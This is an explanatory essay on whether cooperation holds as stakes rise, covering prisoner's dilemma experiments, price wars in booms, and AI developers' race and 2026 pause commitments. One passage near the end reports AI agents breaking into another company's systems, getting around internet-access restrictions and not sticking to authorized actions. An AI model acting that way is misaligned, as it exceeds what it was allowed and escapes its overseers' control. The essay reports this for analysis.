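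Clark and Sefton (2001) ran sequential prisoner's dilemmas in Britain and the United States. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they examined, which suggests that people were reciprocating and not simply being generous to everyone. But second movers returned cooperation significantly less often when doubling T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, made it more expensive to do so.

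This happened even though different people played the two versions. In the simultaneous games described earlier, people who saw only one value of T did not respond to it. Second movers may respond more because they know the other player has cooperated, so they are sure to get T if they defect. The experiments also differed in other ways. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) point out in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that doubling T meant mutual cooperation no longer produced the largest combined earnings. A second mover who cared about the total would then have had a reason other than greed to defect. Clark and Sefton's participants also played ten times with changing partners and learned the result each time, so those with the higher T had more chances to be cheated and to become less cooperative.

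Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, avoided both problems. They used the same eight sets of payoffs as in the simultaneous games, so mutual cooperation always produced the largest total payoff, and participants received no results until the end. The 138 online workers and 152 Nottingham students each stated what they would do as first mover and how they would respond as second mover to cooperation and to defection. A randomly chosen game then determined their pay.

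Depending on the payoffs, between 27 and 48 percent of the online workers were conditional cooperators, who cooperated only if the first mover had. The range for students was almost identical. People were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less and when it would harm the first mover more. More than 70 percent of participants in each group changed their response as second mover at least once. Gächter, Lee and Sefton report that only 13 percent of the online workers were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and another 13 percent defected throughout.

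Some of this switching would probably have happened even if the payoffs had stayed the same. Baader and colleagues cite an experiment by Muller and others in which people made the same choices in a public goods game five times with identical payoffs, and only 37 percent gave the same answers each time. The direction of the switches is therefore more informative than how often they happened.

Even the direction of the effect could come from error, if people who care only about money make more mistakes when mistakes cost them little. In another experiment, Baader and colleagues therefore had students play 64 games with different payoffs, enough to estimate each person's preferences separately from their tendency to make mistakes. When the first mover cooperated, 12 percent of second movers always took the larger payoff and 6 percent always cooperated. Most of the others varied their response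 with the payoffs. Overall, 66 percent of second movers placed a clearly positive value on the other player's earnings. People who return cooperation thus seem mostly to weigh the other player's interests against their own, and few follow a principle of cooperating whatever the payoffs.

These experiments made defection more tempting relative to the other payoffs, so they don't show what happens when all the sums grow together. The residents near Tokyo provide a rough comparison. When they had to guess what the other player would do, raising the stakes fivefold reduced cooperation by roughly 35 to 45 points. When they knew the other player had cooperated, it fell by roughly 20 to 27 points, assuming that nearly everyone who returned cooperation at the highest stake also did so at the lowest. So more than half of the fall when they had to guess seems to have come from being less willing to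 return cooperation, and the rest from doubts about the other player or reluctance to take a risk. The Russian workers, by contrast, kept repaying generous wages at far higher stakes.

Letting people see what others have done can still make a large difference. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, compared simultaneous and sequential versions of an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In theory, mutual cooperation is possible under the same conditions in both. But the abstract of an earlier version, *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, reports that cooperation was about 40 percentage points higher when one player could see the other's move, as long as the incentives to cooperate were neither very strong nor very weak. People cooperated in both versions when the incentives were very strong, and hardly anyone cooperated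 in either when they were very weak.

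## One large prize against a long relationship

Players met only once on the game shows and in most of the experiments described so far. When the same players will meet again, even a selfish one may cooperate if the relationship is worth more than today's gain from defecting.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose two selfish players repeat the running example indefinitely. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good (a grim-trigger strategy). Let d be the weight a player gives to a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. This weight may be less than 1 because she is impatient or because the game may stop. If she is perfectly patient and each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, d is 0.9.

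Cooperating in every round is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + dP/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A player with d = 0.9 values steady cooperation at $30 and defection at $14, so she cooperates. If every payoff in every round is 1,000 times as large, she compares $30,000 with $14,000 and still cooperates. The threshold, like the normalised gain, is a ratio of differences between payoffs, so the common factor cancels.

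Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who expect each other to defect forever have no reason to cooperate, however much they value the future. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) found in experiments that cooperation can prevail, but only under stricter conditions.

### When only today's round grows

Now suppose today's payoffs are k times their usual size and all later rounds are ordinary. Defecting gains k(T − R) today and loses R − P in each later round, so cooperation holds as long as

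k(T − R) ≤ d(R − P)/(1 − d)

In the running example, T − R and R − P are both $2, so k can be at most d/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, the limit is 9, so a player who would cooperate in ordinary rounds will defect once today's round is more than nine times the usual size. With d = 0.75 the limit is 3, and with d = 0.99 it is 99. For cooperation to survive a round worth 1,000 times as much as the others, d would have to be about 0.999.

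The limit depends on how the large round affects later rounds. The table shows how the limit changes in the running example when d is 0.9.

| What follows the large round | Largest k at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Only ordinary rounds | 9 |
| Each later round has a 10 percent chance of being just as large | 81 |
| The relationship has an even chance of ending, whatever the players do | 4.5 |
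| Someone who defects now earns $2 instead of $1 in each later round | 4.5 |
| The relationship certainly ends | None |

A large prize is much less dangerous if similar prizes will come up again, because a player who defects today also loses her share of those. A prize is most dangerous when it ends the relationship. For example, a firm that wins a large enough contract may no longer need its partner, or may be able to drive the partner out of business. This is also why it matters whether a lead in AI would be decisive. If the winner can earn at least R per round without the other's cooperation, she loses nothing by ending the relationship, so a selfish player will defect even when the prize is no larger than usual.

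Experiments confirm that people cooperate less when they have no future interactions to consider. According to *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, 9 percent of choices were cooperative in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 38 percent when each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another.

If both players know which round will be the last, selfish players should defect from the start, by the same backward reasoning as in the centipede game. People don't quite do this. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that initial cooperation depended significantly on the details of the game, which it would not if everyone reasoned backwards. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues found that when players could change their choices almost continuously, cooperation was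 easier to sustain with a known end than with a random one. Players still tended to defect near the end, but they waited longer as they gained experience. Earlier cooperation may therefore survive the knowledge that a decisive prize is coming, even if cooperation fails when the prize arrives.

### Price wars in booms

The idea that a temporarily large prize can disrupt a stable relationship comes from Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). They studied a few firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement, each not undercutting the others as long as the others do the same. For the firms, though not their customers, this is cooperation in a social dilemma.

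*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), an earlier version of the article, models N identical firms that learn the level of demand at the start of each period and then set their prices. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market. If each firm would otherwise have earned Π, the cheat earns almost NΠ, a gain of almost (N − 1)Π. The others then cut their prices to cost forever, so the cheat loses all future profits. The gain depends on current demand and the loss on average future demand, so the gain exceeds the loss in a big enough boom.

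The firms can still cooperate when this happens. Suppose each of two firms can earn $10 million in an ordinary year and $100 million in a boom year at the price that maximizes their joint profit. One year in ten is a boom, and d is 0.8, so losing a dollar in every later year is equivalent to losing $4 today. If the firms tried to earn $100 million each in a boom, each would gain by undercutting the other. But they can lower their boom prices until each earns $60 million. An average year is then worth $15 million to each firm, so a firm that cheated would lose $60 million in future profits, just enough to cancel its gain from cheating.

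Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can only choose between full cooperation and full competition. In the example, these firms would earn nothing in boom years, and a firm that cheated in an ordinary year would gain $10 million and lose $36 million. Cooperation would therefore lapse in every boom and resume afterwards. The firms would not treat the lapse as a betrayal, because they would all expect it, but they would be worse off than if they could cooperate partially.

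Larger stakes don't always make cheating more tempting in this model. If costs rise steeply with output, a firm that undercuts the others can't serve the whole market. When demand rises and the price stays the same, it earns no more by cheating than before, while cooperating becomes more profitable. The model's result also depends on booms being unpredictable. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, notes that later theorists reached the same result for some regular business cycles but the opposite one for other patterns of demand. For example, if a boom today means even better years are coming, a firm has more to lose by cheating.

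As evidence for the theory, Rotemberg and Saloner cited price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong. But Rojas reports that Glenn Ellison (1994) found that the railroad data fit a rival theory better. In that theory, price wars follow unexpectedly weak demand because firms can't tell it apart from cheating by a competitor. A 2003 study by Judith Chevalier and others also found little support for Rotemberg and Saloner's explanation of why some goods are cheaper when demand for them peaks. Firms hide collusion because it is illegal, so field data can rarely show whether the theory is right.

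### Booms in the laboratory

Rojas tested the theory with 288 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each student played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for 33 rounds. Each round had a 20 percent chance of small payoffs, a 60 percent chance of medium payoffs and a 20 percent chance of large payoffs. Medium payoffs were about three and a half times the small ones, and large payoffs were about three and a half times the medium ones, so the relative temptation to defect was almost the same at all three sizes.

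In one group of sessions, students knew the size of each round before they chose. Half of this group played a version designed to make defecting in a large round worth more than the future cooperation they would lose by it. The other half played a control version with a higher reward for mutual cooperation. The gains in the table are in experimental dollars, each worth 10 cents.

| Size of round | Gain from defecting, main version | Both cooperated | Gain from defecting, control version | Both cooperated |
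|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 | 58% | 1.0 | 76% |
| Medium | 5 | 52% | 3.5 | 70% |
| Large | 17 | 42% | 12 | 65% |

Rojas calculated how much a player who defected would lose from the end of future cooperation, with d = 0.75. The loss was 15.96 in the main version, less than the gain of 17 from defecting in a large round. In the control version it was 21.90, more than the gain from defecting in a round of any size. As predicted, cooperation fell more clearly in large rounds in the main version, then quickly recovered. Another group of students learned the size of each round only after choosing, so they could not single out large rounds for defection. In the main version, these pairs cooperated 59 percent of the time overall, compared with 51 percent for pairs who knew the size beforehand. In the control version there was no difference.

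The match with the theory is weaker than it looks, because students knew that they would play at least 30 rounds. The first large round was the sixth. A player who defected then would gain 17 experimental dollars, but could expect to lose about 128 over the next 24 rounds if their partner never cooperated again. A selfish player who made this calculation would have cooperated. The students may have responded to the size of the prize without weighing it against the rest of the relationship, which would also explain why cooperation fell somewhat in the control version. Only 24 pairs played each version with the sizes known in advance, and the gain from defecting in a large round was just $1.70.

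The abstract of the published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), describes the result more strongly than the earlier version did. It reports that collusion "falls dramatically" before unusually large demand and then returns to high levels. It also describes the effect of advance information on cooperation more favourably.

A later experiment suggests that relationships can be sturdier than the theory implies. In Kloosterman (2019), *Cooperation in stochastic games*, the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma changed at random. Experienced players cooperated more when they could expect conditions that favoured cooperation. But earlier rounds influenced them more than the theory predicts, and many kept cooperating after conditions had changed so much that selfish players could no longer sustain cooperation.

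### Starting small

Stakes that grow steadily can make cooperation easier. If each round's payoffs are g times those of the round before, a player weighs the future as if d were dg. In the running example, a player with d = 0.45 will defect if the stakes stay the same. If they grow by 20 percent each round, dg is 0.54 and she can cooperate, because she always has more to lose in the future than to gain by defecting today. This works only as long as she expects the growth to continue, and it fails in a final round, however small the first one was.

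In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) asked whether starting small also helps in a relationship of only two rounds, where a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the second. They had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin each play 20 two-round games, always with a new partner. In each round, a player could take x points for herself or give the other player 3x, so T was 4x, R was 3x, P was x and S was zero. The two values of x always added up to 10, but the computer varied the split between rounds.

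| Share of the stakes in the second round | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the second round | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

A pair could earn between 20 points, if both always defected, and 60, if both always cooperated. Earnings were highest when the second round had 60 percent of the stakes. A curve fitted to all the games put the best share at 65 percent, and Andreoni and Samuelson concluded that the second round should be one and a half to two times as large as the first. The gain over two equal rounds was only about 1.5 points, but pairs earned much less when nearly all the money was in one round.

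When the first round is smaller, players risk less money by showing they are willing to cooperate, and when the second is larger, they gain more from winning their partner's trust. But someone who plans to defect in the second round has the same reason to cooperate in the first. If the first round is too small, nearly everyone cooperates, so players learn little about their partners. In games where both rounds were worth something, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times. Both cooperated again in the second round in only 26 of those games, and both defected in 127. Trust built over small sums is therefore a poor guide to behaviour when the next prize is nine times as large.

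Andreoni and Samuelson's model assumed that the size of the stakes would not affect behaviour in a single game, but students in the experiment cooperated more readily in rounds with less at stake, even after accounting for whether the round came first or second. Yet whether a session paid 2 or 6 cents per point made no significant difference. Students could compare the stakes of different rounds within a session, but they saw only one rate of pay. This matches the contrast between the residents near Tokyo, who saw several stakes, and the Cape Town pupils, who saw only one. However, the sessions with the lower rate also paid a $5 show-up fee, so the value of a point was not the only difference between sessions.

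In a follow-up, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players set the stakes. Each player proposed how to divide them between the two rounds, and the computer picked one proposal at random without revealing whose it was. Earnings again peaked when 60 percent of the stakes were in the second round, and players moved towards this division as they gained experience. When the division was close to this one, pairs also earned more if it had been chosen by the players than if it had been set by the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players may cooperate more when they recognize that their partners understand the strategy.

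Starting small may also help larger groups. Andreoni and colleagues cite experiments by Yoshio Kamijo, Hiroki Ozono and others in which rising stakes helped people coordinate in public goods games. They also cite research by James Rauch and Joel Watson suggesting that commercial partners in developing countries often begin with small orders.

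## What holding back costs an AI developer

A firm in the price-war model that undercuts its rivals gains sales today but loses sales later. A frontier developer that could slow down faces a similar choice, but pressing ahead may also cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the developer. Some developers have said they would hold back if their rivals did. A conditional pause commitment is a promise to stop or slow development if stated conditions hold. Whether a developer would want to keep one depends on how it ranks the four outcomes in the table, which are described from the point of view of the developer in the rows.

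| | The rival holds back | The rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R: both go on selling existing models, keep their positions and have more time for safety work | S: the developer loses customers and ground, and still faces any harm the rival causes |
| **Press ahead** | T: the developer gains customers and a lead, at some risk of disaster | P: both keep competing, at greater risk |

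### Estimating the payoffs in money

The cost of holding back is easiest to quantify for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million | Prospectus |
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
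| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| Future spending on computing | $417 billion to $807 billion | Press tallies; the higher one includes conditional agreements |
| Value of the company in October | About $1.5 trillion | Some investors' estimates, unconfirmed |

The figures for the first half of the year come from *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals* in The Indian Express. The third-quarter revenue comes from the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who cites Bloomberg in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The valuation comes from *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, which attributes it to Reuters and adds that the valuation had recently been about $2 trillion.

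Anthropic could survive a long pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and although it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by its rising value. The greater danger is that customers would leave. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue. At the third-quarter revenue rate, that share is worth over $13 billion a quarter.

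A developer that stopped releasing models would not lose all of this revenue, because customers would keep using the old models until a rival offered something better. If the rivals had stopped too, few customers would have a reason to leave. But if 25% of the revenue went to rivals that had pressed ahead, the developer would lose more than $3 billion in three months. This difference between S and R is why a delay that would cost little if the whole industry joined can be expensive for a company that delays alone.

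Revenue growth gives another rough estimate of the cost. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, a six-week delay that pushed all later growth back by six weeks would lower the next quarter's revenue by about $4 billion. The actual cost of a short delay is probably smaller, since existing models also attract new customers.

Both sums are small compared with the company's value. If Anthropic alone held back and lost its position and a tenth of its value, the loss would be $150 billion at the October estimate. It might gain about as much by pressing ahead while a rival of similar size held back. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that T and S depend much more on whether a lead lasts than on a few months' sales.

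The difference between R and P is harder to estimate. Competition is expensive for developers. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. A joint slowdown would relieve some of that pressure, but developers have already signed long contracts for computing power. Anthropic expects to owe one supplier about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Over six weeks, Anthropic would owe more than $4 billion even if it trained nothing, although it could use the computers to serve customers or do safety research.

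There is little direct evidence of what AI developers have lost by holding back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei had an interest in presenting the loss as large. When Anthropic announced a six-week training delay on November 30, its shares rose by about 7 percent. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but the rise is weak evidence for this because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

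### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In commercial terms alone, the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out and disputes a payoff table of this kind, which it attributes to supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It argues that these supporters overestimate the gains from winning, that speed comes at the expense of safety, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

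Whether that objection succeeds depends on how much a developer would suffer from its own recklessness. Suppose pressing ahead would gain it $150 billion while its rivals held back, but would also add a probability q of a catastrophe that it regards as a loss of L. It prefers to hold back along with its rivals if

qL > $150 billion

If the developer counts only its own value of $1.5 trillion, q has to be above 10 percent. If it also counts the harm to everyone else and puts the total at 100 times as much, q only has to be above 0.1 percent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal form requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Its directors decide how much weight each gets.

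Different answers lead to different games.

| Ranking of outcomes | Game | What would get both developers to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties for pressing ahead, or future dealings worth more than the gain from it |
| R > T > P > S | Assurance game | Confidence that the other will hold back |
| T > R > S > P | Chicken | Fear that the other will press ahead regardless is not enough, since it makes only one of them yield |
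| T > P > R > S | No dilemma | Nothing, because both prefer the race |

In an assurance game, each developer most prefers mutual restraint, and neither has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. Mutual racing can also persist, because a developer that expects its rival to race would rather race than fall behind. Suppose a developer values mutual restraint at 100, racing while its rival holds back at 90, mutual racing at 40, and holding back while its rival races at 10. It does better on average by holding back only if it thinks the rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If there are four such rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome by racing, and they decide independently, each must be more than about 93 percent likely to hold back.

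The number of serious competitors therefore matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes may be too far behind to affect what the leading companies do, but one reckless developer near the front could.

It is hard to tell from a developer's statements which game it thinks it is playing. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to hold back, so it has just as much reason to say it will slow down if they do. Knowing whether a developer would want a pause if everyone really took part would reveal more, and Mowshowitz puts that question to Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then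 build powerful AI first, which is an objection to S, the outcome of holding back alone. He also points to AI's potential benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, so he may prefer some continued development even to a universal pause.

### When a small lead decides the race

If a lead in AI would be decisive, the prospect of future dealings can't sustain restraint, as with any prize that ends a relationship. Commercial experience so far suggests that leads are short. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

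AI systems that improve AI could change this, because the first developer to build them might pull further ahead each month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this kind of self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes it will lose otherwise has a strong reason to press ahead, even if that belief is wrong.

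*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

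Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader can choose any level of safety up to its lead divided by the level of enmity (D/e) without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the teams are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

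Because disaster is as bad for the winner in this model as for anyone else, the race would be an assurance game if the teams could choose only complete safety or none. But they can also choose levels in between. If two evenly matched teams both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1 − e/2. If one cuts its safety to 0.99, it wins for certain and has an expected payoff of 0.99, so it gains by cutting whenever e is above 0.02. Fear of disaster deters a developer from abandoning safety altogether, but much less from cutting it slightly to get ahead, and its rival then has the same reason to cut a little more.

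Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The second finding complicates the usual case for openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Outside inspectors could reassure developers that a rival is taking precautions, but if they also revealed that the rival was close behind, the leader might take fewer precautions.

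### An AI race with human players

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. They analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

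Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and more if they chose unsafe development. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had done so, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The table gives the average points a player would earn in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules assuming one player's setback doesn't change the other's winnings.

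| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the choice between always safe and always unsafe is not a social dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At the higher risk levels, two players who had to choose one policy for the whole race would be in an assurance game. But a player who can take just one risk wins the prize by half a step with little chance of a setback, so the temptation is to cheat slightly, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

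Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponents. When a player had just played safe and the two were level, the odds of her choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

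The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were ahead chose unsafe less often, but the effect was barely significant in one statistical model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The players' responses to their opponents resemble the conditional cooperation described earlier, and in this experiment both sides could see each other's moves. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out harm to others. The prize was also the same in every version, so the results don't show whether players would have raced harder for a larger one.

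### Pauses and promises in 2026

Several frontier developers slowed down or promised to in 2026, but mostly not because a rival had done so. Anthropic weakened its earlier promise in February, when it replaced its scaling policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), by the news site Transformer.

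Anthropic defended the change by arguing in the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If this is right, S is worse than P for the public as well as for the company, and even a developer that cared only about safety would refuse to stop alone. However, Anthropic has an interest in believing this argument because it is in the race itself.

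The new policy makes restraint conditional on Anthropic's lead rather than on its rivals' behaviour. A developer with a long lead can pause without being overtaken, so the policy promises restraint mainly when Anthropic would lose little by it. A rival can remove the obligation just by staying close behind.

In June, Anthropic published a report that came closer to conditional cooperation. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company was willing to pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. In its later commentary, Tech Trenches dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That may be true, but a developer that sincerely wanted mutual restraint would attach the same condition. No one has met the condition, so the promise remains untested.

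Many employees seem to see this as a coordination problem. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Because they asked only for the ability to slow down, signing does not show that someone would prefer a pause today.

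OpenAI did stop some work, but after incidents of its own. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The same month, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stick to what it was authorized to do.

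A company has reason to stop using a product that breaks into other people's computers, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic likewise suspended some security tests and higher-risk training after its own models reached outside systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Both companies' decisions show that developers sometimes accept delays despite competition. They held back at around the same time, but they had similar problems, so the timing isn't evidence that either was responding to the other's restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

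The clearest case of one developer answering another followed Amodei's September 12 essay calling on the industry to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarizes the three steps Amodei proposed: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with others, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

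This is evidence that a visible first move can prompt a rival to match it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and by matching the move OpenAI also avoided looking less responsible than its competitor. Even this step has been difficult to carry out. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

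Meta did not join the call. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Someone who thinks each company can manage the risks alone may not believe there is a social dilemma to solve. Meta's position also matters to the other companies, because an agreement among four gives each of them less assurance if a fifth may press ahead. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

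In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Mowshowitz took the document to mean that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to slow down beyond admitting evaluators. But Anthropic also disclosed there that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches treats the delay he announced and the one in the prospectus as the same.

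Amodei said the November delay was due to the need for better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), and that no incident had caused it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It continued smaller-scale research, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

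Unlike the June offer, this delay did not depend on what rivals did, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage alone than that it will cooperate if rivals do. Rivals looking for assurance would also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay, because outsiders have little way to check it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic released new models three weeks before the announcement.

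A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal concerned future systems, whereas Anthropic had postponed a training run. Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would lower T by penalizing developers that did not wait, so it could help even if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. It would not bind developers in China, whom Amodei cites as a reason not to pause.

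## Whether results from individuals carry over to AI developers

The slowdowns of 2026 were too few, and had too many causes, to show how often developers cooperate when billions are at stake. Experiments with individuals provide far more data, and someone optimistic about AI developers could use them to argue as follows.

1. People cooperate about as often for large sums as for small ones, at least over the range that researchers have tested.
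2. The cooperation rate stays level beyond that range, up to billions of dollars.
3. The amount of money at issue is the right measure of how high the stakes are.
4. A company decides as a person would who has just won the money.
5. If each developer is as likely to cooperate as a game-show contestant, restraint will hold.

Kocher and colleagues made part of this extrapolation when they wrote that their result in Cape Town probably extends to "exceptionally high stakes". Their evidence was the game show *Friend or Foe*, where the largest prize was $16,400.

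### Where cooperation does fall

Most studies suggest that cooperation hardly changes over the range of stakes tested. Van den Assem and colleagues write that earlier research generally finds no effect of stakes, even when the stakes equal several months' wages, except that people accept lower offers in ultimatum games when more money is involved.

Other exceptions include *Golden Balls* finalists with small jackpots, players of the centipede game, senders in Bangladesh and the residents near Tokyo, who all cooperated less as the stakes rose. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a dictator game in which the median gift fell from 40 to 20 percent when the sum rose from $10 to $100. In another experiment, a rise from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference.

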